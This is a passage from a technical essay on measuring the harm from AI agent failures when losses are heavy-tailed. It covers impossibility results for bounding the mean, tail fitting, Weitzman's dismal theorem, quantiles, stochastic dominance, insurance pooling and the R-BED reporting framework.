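In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that the difficulty extends beyond these methods. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) states their theorem for a set of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one distribution, and any mixture of two distributions is also in the set. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026), if a test of whether the mean exceeds some value has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in the set,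 it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any true excess. A developer could do as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

For costs, the same reasoning rules out a useful upper bound on the mean. Gat (2008), in *A rigorous lower confidence bound for the expectation*, gives the example of a loss with probability 1/n². A sample of size n will probably miss it, but if the loss is large enough, it can raise the mean by any amount.

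Suppose agent A has a mean severity of $5,000. Agent B is identical except that one incident in 100 million costs $100 trillion, which adds $1 million to its mean. A sample of 10,000 incidents from agent B has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such a loss. If a method gives a valid 95% upper bound on the mean for both agents, its bound must be above $1 million in at least 95% of agent B's samples. Nearly all of those samples could equally have come from agent A, so the bound must also be above $1 million in about 95% of agent A's samples, although agent A's true mean is $5,000. The same argument holds for any amount above $1 million if the rare loss is made large enough. A method that is valid for all such agents must therefore give an infinite upper bound about 95% of the time.

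Every version of agent B in this argument has a finite mean, a finite variance and a largest possible loss, so assuming only that some ceiling exists does not help. The developer has to specify the ceiling, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) does by assuming a known interval. *Can we have it all?* (2025) restricts the moments of the distribution instead. For example, a known limit on the average squared cost would also limit how much a rare loss could add to the mean.

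A named ceiling on cost makes an upper bound on the mean possible, but the bound may be too high to be useful, as in the earlier case of trials without a failure. With a $1 trillion ceiling, a valid 95% upper bound could not be much below $300 million per incident, even if 10,000 incidents had caused no measurable cost.

### A lower bound without assumptions about the tail

The argument with agents A and B rules out an upper bound on expected harm, but not a lower one. An unlikely loss can raise the mean by any amount, but no unlikely event can lower it by an arbitrary amount, because costs cannot be negative. A developer can therefore calculate a valid lower bound from independent incidents without knowing anything about the tail. If gains also counted, an unseen gain could be large enough to make the lower bound fail too.

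Gat's method finds a curve that probably lies below the true exceedance probabilities at all the observed cost levels. The area under this curve, up to the largest observed cost, is a lower bound on the mean. Gat applied it to a disputed survey of violent deaths in Iraq, using counts from 47 clusters of households. The average was 6.4 deaths per cluster, and the usual normal formula gave a 97.5% lower bound of 4.0. Two versions of the rigorous method gave lower but still informative bounds of 2.3 and 2.8.

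Zhu and Duchi study a sharper test, based on a likelihood ratio, that we can describe as a series of bets. To test whether the mean is at most m, a gambler starts with $1 and multiplies it by

1 − t + tXᵢ/m

after each cost Xᵢ, where t is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If the mean is at most m, the gambler cannot expect to gain. The test chooses the best t in hindsight and rejects m at the 5% level if the final amount is at least $20. Choosing t in hindsight might seem to invalidate the test, but Zhu and Duchi prove that it doesn't, which confirms a conjecture that Wang and Zhao made in 2003. For the nine costs, the test gives a 95% lower bound of about $3,900.

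When the mean is infinite, a lower bound of this kind keeps rising as incidents accumulate. In the running example, the simpler version of Gat's bound would be about $8,000 after 10,000 incidents and $34,000 after 100 million, at 95% confidence. Such a bound could justify withdrawing an agent if it exceeds the limit set for expected harm. A low bound cannot justify releasing an agent, because the expected harm could still be much higher.

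### Fitting a tail and averaging over the doubt

The remaining option is to assume a form for the tail. A developer who fits a Pareto distribution can use the estimated tail index α to calculate the mean, including the part from losses too rare to observe. With a minimum loss θ of $1,000, an estimate of α = 1.05 gives a mean of $21,000, and any estimate of 1 or less gives an infinite mean.

Sampling error can make the estimated mean infinite even when the true mean is finite. With 25 losses and a true α of 1.25, there is about an 11% chance that the estimated α will be 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean.

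A Bayesian analysis replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over α and averages the mean severity over it. The result is infinite if the distribution puts any weight on values of 1 or below. More data will usually shrink that weight if the true α is above 1, but no finite sample will remove it. Even ruling out those values in advance may not make the average finite. If α is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the average is still infinite, because α/(α − 1) grows too fast near 1.

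A ceiling on harm makes the mean finite, but the least likely hypothesis often still determines most of it. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that α is 2, for which the mean is $2,000, and gives a 1% chance to α = 0.5. With a $1 trillion ceiling, the mean for α = 0.5 is about $63 million. The weighted average of the two means is about $634,000, and all but $2,000 of that comes from the 1% chance that α = 0.5. With a $100 trillion ceiling, the weighted average is about $6.3 million. Cirillo and Taleb's method also requires a ceiling and doesn't avoid this sensitivity.

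### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known version of this problem comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in about two centuries. The answer depends on how poor people might be by then, since an extra unit is worth more to the poor. Under the standard utility function he used, with a risk aversion of 2, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable if consumption falls to half its present level, and 10,000 times as valuable if it falls to 1%.

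Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite, because extreme poverty is very unlikely. But people have to infer the standard deviation from a finite number of observations. When Weitzman averaged over that uncertainty, the normal distribution became a Student t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The probability that log consumption falls by y then declines like a power of y, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with y, so the expected value is infinite for any finite number of observations.

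Consumption cannot fall below zero, so the loss in dollars has a ceiling even in this case. The infinity comes from the value of a dollar to a person, which grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. So a limit on monetary losses does not guarantee a finite expected harm if we measure harm as lost welfare.

Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, derived from the value society places on avoiding its own destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected value of the extra unit of consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival increases. Enough data would make the estimate converge for any fixed minimum, but however much data there is, a low enough minimum will dominate the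 result. Weitzman objected that simply imposing a bound makes the result depend on a bound nobody understands. He made an exception for risks that can affect only a small part of society's wealth, which would cover many narrowly restricted AI agents.

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but his *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concluded that the theorem's conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain scenarios. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) objected that the utility function has absurd implications. For example, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

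Nordhaus also argued that evidence can limit the tail. Weitzman had assumed a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 12°C, and cited a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a finite limit removes the infinity. Weitzman had partly anticipated this objection in his original paper, arguing that the damage from extreme warming would remain almost unbounded for practical purposes even if the warming had a limit.

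Nordhaus then examined declines in output per person in 188 countries over ten-year periods between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponents were mostly around 4, and about 2.4 for the worst declines. In his simplified version of the theorem, an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because every country in the data survived and most could trade with others that were doing better.

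Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He said his argument did not depend on its particular mathematical form, and noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models. Those models assume that damage grows roughly with the square of warming, a formula economists chose for convenience. Other formulas that fit equally well at low temperatures can imply much stricter limits on emissions.

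Nordhaus is right that modest changes to the assumptions remove the infinity, but the finite answer still depends on assumptions about extreme losses that the available data can't test. The same is true for AI losses with an uncertain ceiling. Nordhaus's most practical objection is that the theorem does not compare policies. For example, if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the expected loss might be infinite whatever society did, and those asteroids would not affect the choice of policy.

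## What can be reported and decided without an expected harm?

A developer who cannot estimate expected harm can still report how likely a loss of a given size is, and the average loss when each loss is counted only up to a stated amount. These quantities are finite however heavy the tail is, but some can be poorly known because they depend on losses that nobody has observed.

### Quantities that stay finite

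A quantile is the cost that a stated share of incidents does not exceed, and it is finite even when the mean is infinite. Insurers and bank regulators call it Value-at-Risk. In the running example (Pareto severity, θ = $1,000, α = 0.8), the 99% quantile is about $316,000 and the 99.9% quantile is about $5.6 million.

A sample of costs can also give an upper bound on a quantile without any knowledge of the tail, which is impossible for the mean. The chance that 299 independent costs all fall below the 99% quantile is at most 0.99^299, or about 5%, so the largest of them is a valid 95% upper confidence bound on that quantile. The same bound for the 99.9% quantile needs 2,995 costs. The bound can be loose. In the running example, the largest of 299 costs is typically about $2 million, six times the true 99% quantile.

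A quantile does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are. If every loss above $316,000 became a thousand times larger, the 99% quantile would stay the same. Expected shortfall, the mean loss beyond a quantile, is meant to correct this weakness, and regulators use it alongside Value-at-Risk. But Chen and Wang note that it can be infinite when the mean is, so it is of little use for such losses. The losses beyond any quantile of a Pareto distribution are themselves Pareto with the same α, so their mean is 6 times the quantile at α = 1.2, 21 times at α = 1.05, and infinite if α is 1 or less. Any finite list of losses still gives a finite expected shortfall, so a developer could easily publish one without noticing that the true value is infinite.

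One replacement is Range Value-at-Risk, which averages the losses between two quantiles. In the running example, the average loss between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles is about $1.1 million. This is more informative than a single quantile, but it leaves out the worst incident in a thousand.

Expected cost within a layer is more useful for decisions about money. For the layer from a to b it is the area under the exceedance curve between the two amounts:

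expected cost in the layer = ∫ P(X > x) dx (from a to b).

This equals the capped mean at b minus the capped mean at a. A developer who publishes capped means should give them for several ceilings to show how much the choice of ceiling matters. In the running example, at a failure rate of one in a million, the capped mean is 1.6 cents per use with a $1 million ceiling, 7.5 cents with a $1 billion ceiling and 31 cents with a $1 trillion ceiling.

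### A billion uses and a thousand failures

Exceedance probabilities become easier to interpret when they cover a whole deployment. If each of N independent uses fails with a small probability p, the chance of at least one loss above x is approximately

1 − exp(−N × p × P(X > x)).

If an agent is used a billion times and fails once per million uses, it will fail about 1,000 times. In the running example, each failure has a 0.0016% chance of costing more than $1 billion, so the expected number of such losses is 0.016 and the chance of at least one is about 1.6%. The chance that total losses exceed $1 billion is only slightly higher, about 1.7%, because a total that large usually comes from one incident.

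Dependence between failures can't raise the first figure much. The expected number of losses above $1 billion is 0.016 no matter how the failures are related, and the chance of at least one cannot exceed the expected number. But shared flaws can cause several such losses at once, or smaller losses that together exceed $1 billion.

The tail index matters far more. The table keeps the minimum loss at $1,000 and changes only α.

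| Tail index α | Chance of a loss above $1 billion | Expected cost of the first $1 million of each loss | Expected cost from $1 million to $1 billion | Expected cost from $1 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22% | $38 million | $590 million | $9.3 billion |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | $16 million | $59 million | $240 million |
| 1.2 | 0.006% | $4.7 million | $940,000 | $240,000 |

The expected cost of the first $1 million of each loss changes about eightfold between the top and bottom rows, while that of the top layer changes about 40,000-fold. A developer who is unsure of α can therefore report the lowest layer with some confidence, but should give a range for the others.

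Data on moderately large losses would narrow that range. If the developer knew from experience that 0.4% of failures cost more than $1 million, and was unsure of α only for larger losses, the chance of a loss above $1 billion would be 6% for α = 0.6 and 0.1% for α = 1.2. The two estimates would differ by a factor of about 60, compared with 3,500 in the table.

Without any assumption about the tail, the data provide very little information about losses this large. If none of 1,000 past failures cost more than $1 billion, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a failure will cost that much is about 0.3%. At that bound, a deployment with another 1,000 failures would have about a 95% chance of at least one such loss.

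Even a rough exceedance probability can guide a decision. If a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance of a loss above $1 billion, the agent in the middle row needs about 16 times fewer failures, and the agent in the top row about 250 times fewer. The company could do this by making the agent more reliable or by deploying it less. Expected harm would still be infinite in both cases, so the company could not use it to decide how far to reduce failures.

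### Ranking two models without means

Model A is safer than model B in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if A is no more likely than B to exceed any cost level:

P(cost of A > x) ≤ P(cost of B > x) for every x.

If the two models have the same severity distribution and A fails less often, A is safer in this sense. The definition doesn't use means. Chen and Wang explain that whenever A is safer in this sense, one can pair the two models' outcomes, without changing either distribution, so that A's cost never exceeds B's. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should then prefer A, whatever their attitude to risk. The ranking also holds for the total cost of any number of independent uses.

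Testing for dominance means comparing how often the two models exceed particular cost levels, and these comparisons become more reliable with more data. When B fails twice as often as A in the running example, ranking the models by average cost gives the wrong order about 18% of the time, however many trials there are. If the models are ranked by their number of incidents above $100,000 instead, the chance of error is less than one in a million by the time A has had 4,000 failures and B has had 8,000. The expected counts at that point are about 100 for A and 200 for B.

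Dominance gives no ranking if the two exceedance curves cross. For example, a safeguard might add $500 of paperwork to the cheapest half of incidents but save $100,000 on every incident that would have cost more than $1 million. With the safeguard, an incident would be more likely to cost over $1,400 but less likely to cost over $5 million.

The overtaking criterion can handle this case. Chen and Wang adapted it from the economics of capital accumulation, where it serves to compare plans whose expected utility is infinite. Instead of calculating two means and subtracting, it subtracts first. Let Q_A(p) and Q_B(p) be the quantiles of the two costs, and let v(x) measure how bad a loss of x is. The criterion prefers A if

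∫ [v(Q_A(p)) − v(Q_B(p))] dp (from 0 to 1) < 0.

If we count losses in plain dollars, v(x) = x. The safeguard adds $500 to the cost of half of all incidents, or $250 on average, and saves $100,000 on 0.4% of all incidents, or about $400 on average. Under the overtaking criterion, the safeguard is better by about $150 per incident, although the mean cost is infinite with or without it. The overtaking criterion gives the same ranking as dominance whenever dominance ranks two models.

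The overtaking criterion is less convincing when the tail indices differ. In an earlier example, model A had α = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.08%, and model B had α = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.8%. Their curves cross at $10 trillion, so neither dominates. The criterion ranks B as better because A's heavier tail makes the integral infinite, but that ranking depends entirely on losses above $10 trillion. If every loss is capped at $1 trillion, A dominates B. If the cap is $100 trillion, the curves still cross, but A has the lower capped mean, at about $5,300 per use compared with $6,300 for B. A developer who believes losses are capped at either level should choose A.

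Neither method gives a ranking if the curves keep crossing and the differences in each direction add up to infinity. For example, suppose A's incidents cost $4,000 with probability 3/4, $16,000 with probability 3/16, and so on, with each cost four times the last and a quarter as likely. B's cost $2,000 with probability 1/2, $8,000 with probability 3/8, $32,000 with probability 3/32, and so on, following the same pattern from $8,000 onward. The areas between the two exceedance curves alternate forever between $1,000 in favour of B and $1,000 in favour of A, so their sum never settles on a value. More often, the developer doesn't know which model has the heavier tail. With 25 large losses from each model, the two estimates of α would usually be too imprecise to tell.

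### When pooling makes losses worse

Insurance normally relies on pooling, where many people share their losses so that each pays close to the average. But Chen and colleagues proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that pooling independent Pareto losses with α ≤ 1 makes each person's share more likely to exceed any given level above the minimum loss.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for very high levels. The average of n losses exceeds x mainly when one of them exceeds nx, which has a probability of about n × P(X > nx), or

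n^(1−α) × P(X > x).

Sharing losses equally among 100 companies makes each company about 2.5 times as likely to pay more than a given very large amount if α = 0.8, but only about 40% as likely if α = 1.2.

The theorem has three main conditions. First, the losses must have an infinite mean and a suitable distribution. A simple test is whether 1/P(X > x) is concave in x, meaning it never curves upwards. For a Pareto loss this function is (x/θ)^α, which is concave if α is 1 or less. Second, the losses must all follow the same distribution. Third, they must be independent or negatively related in a particular way, so that one small loss makes it less likely that the others are all small.

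The theorem also covers losses that happen rarely, as AI incidents do. It allows each loss to occur only when an event triggers it, such as an agent's failure. The triggers can be related to one another in any way, but they must be independent of the sizes of the losses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attack that makes failures more likely and the resulting losses larger.

Later work relaxes the other conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, prove the result for one kind of positive dependence, in which a common shock affects all the losses. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* drops the requirement of identical distributions for some classes of independent losses. It compares a pool with a company that bears one whole loss, picked at random with probabilities equal to the pool's weights. For these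 classes, if wᵢ is the weight of loss i, then

P(pooled loss > x) ≥ w₁ P(X₁ > x) + … + wₙ P(Xₙ > x).

An insurer that knows how likely each customer's loss is to exceed x can use this as a lower bound for the pool.

Policy limits change the result, because a loss with a limit has a finite mean. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, show that the average of n pooled losses is still more likely than a single loss to exceed a given amount, but only for amounts up to c/n, where c is the limit on each loss and the shares are equal. For ten losses from the running example with a $1 million limit on each, c/n is $100,000. A single loss exceeds $50,000 with probability 4.4%, and the average of ten exceeds it with probability at least 6.8%. At $500,000 the effect is reversed, with a probability of 0.7% for a single loss and far below one in a million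 for the average of ten.

With 10,000 policies, c/n is $100, which is less than the smallest possible loss, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to avoid pooling. Ordinary insurance therefore works for heavy-tailed losses if each policy has a limit and the losses are close to independent. A deductible, under which the customer pays the first part of each loss, doesn't have the same effect as a limit. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that pooling remains harmful when insurers cover everything above a threshold without a limit.

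The risk-exchange paper also models a market where each company begins with one infinite-mean loss. In equilibrium, companies might swap whole losses but would not share them. They could still gain by transferring losses to outsiders who have no such losses and can tolerate more risk. For AI developers, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a dedicated mutual, an insurer that its members own. If a mutual pooled unlimited, independent losses with α ≤ 1, each member would become more likely to exceed its reserves. A mutual that covered only a fixed layer could avoid this, and might reduce losses by enforcing safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests catastrophe bonds and government backstops, both of which move losses to outsiders.

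### Insurance practice in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers price AI policies by starting with expected loss, estimated from performance tests and records of how customers use their agents. Insurers would then adjust this estimate for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry, and add a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once. This is reasonable for a policy with a limit, because the insurer needs only the expected cost of the part of each loss that the policy covers.

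Most insurers don't price the risk. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents came from silent coverage, meaning older policies (for cyberattacks or professional errors, for example) that may cover AI losses without mentioning them. Insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI, which limit what they can lose but leave the businesses that use the agents to bear the same losses.

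The paper argues that limits on policies that explicitly cover AI could reach billions of dollars by 2030. It predicts that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that larger ones would be nearly uninsurable without government help. It also recommends that insurers exclude correlated losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at a company that supplies the underlying model.

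Where that line falls strongly affects who bears the expected harm. If we set it at $30 billion for illustration, a deployment with 1,000 failures like those in the running example has about a 0.1% chance of a loss that crosses it. With a $1 trillion ceiling on losses, the amounts by which losses exceed $30 billion make up about half of the expected harm. Private insurers could therefore cover the whole cost in about 999 of 1,000 such deployments and still leave about half of the expected harm to others.

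Insurance claims may also understate the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers suddenly withdrew coverage and companies stopped adopting AI. It compares this with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted major construction projects and grounded commercial flights until governments intervened.

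Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, and uncapped indemnities (promises to pay for other parties' losses). A contractual cap keeps an insurer's expected cost manageable. Without one, the only limit on what the company pays is its own assets, which is a much higher limit.

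### Expected, stressed and tail loss in R-BED

R-BED, the framework Srivastava published in November 2026, separates expected loss, stressed loss (the loss in a stress scenario) and tail loss (a quantile or an expected shortfall). Evaluators report tail loss only if they can defend a particular loss distribution. Otherwise, they report stress scenarios and bounds instead of making up a tail figure.

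A developer must run the stress test even when the expected loss is low. Every severe or irreversible type of harm and every system with authority to act at scale needs at least one stress scenario. Without one, the claim that the organisation could withstand such a loss counts as unresolved. R-BED does not allow full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, but it may allow restricted use if a tested control outside the model prevents that harm from reaching people.

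For the agent with a billion uses, an R-BED report might give an expected cost of $16 million, counting only the first $1 million of each loss. Its stress scenario might be a shared flaw that costs 1,000 customers $5 million each, to test whether the developer could survive a $5 billion bill. The developer would probably have to say that nobody can defend a single distribution for the tail, and could present the range of exceedance probabilities from the table above as a set of assumptions.

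R-BED also has a useful rule for safeguards whose failures may be related. Unless someone has shown that the controls fail independently, it uses the highest possible probability that they fail together. If one control fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, that probability is 10%, compared with 2% if the failures are independent. In the running example, this safer assumption makes every exceedance probability for the agent about five times higher than assuming independence would.

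The framework doesn't fully solve the problem of infinite means. Its formula for expected loss assumes that the expectation exists, but a defensible loss distribution can have an infinite expected shortfall. R-BED also requires evaluators either to give an upper bound on the remaining risk or to state explicitly that they cannot. Without a ceiling on harm, no useful upper bound on expected loss exists, so honest evaluators would often have to state that they cannot give one. Srivastava says that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions, and the framework's worked example, an agent that issues refunds, uses invented data.

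### Where expected loss still works

For routine harms whose cost has a low limit, expected loss is usually the best measure. Suppose a refund agent makes a mistake in 0.8% of uses, and the payment system blocks any refund above $500. The expected cost is at most $4 per use, and an estimate from 100,000 representative trials would have a standard error of at most about 14 cents. Over a million independent uses, the total cost would probably be close to a million times the mean, so the company can budget for it and decide how much a better safeguard is worth.

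The alternatives to expected cost work badly here. Because 99.2% of uses cost nothing, the 99% quantile of the cost per use is $0 and reflects none of the harm. Dominance can also fail to rank two agents that expected cost can rank. If one agent loses $100 in 1% of uses and another loses $400 in 0.5% of uses, their exceedance curves cross, so neither dominates, but the first costs $1 per use on average and the second costs $2.

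The ceiling has to apply to everything the agent can do. A $500 limit on refunds does not limit the total damage if the same agent can also read customer records and send emails. In that case, the developer could use expected cost for mistaken refunds, but would need exceedance probabilities and stress scenarios for a leak of the customer database.
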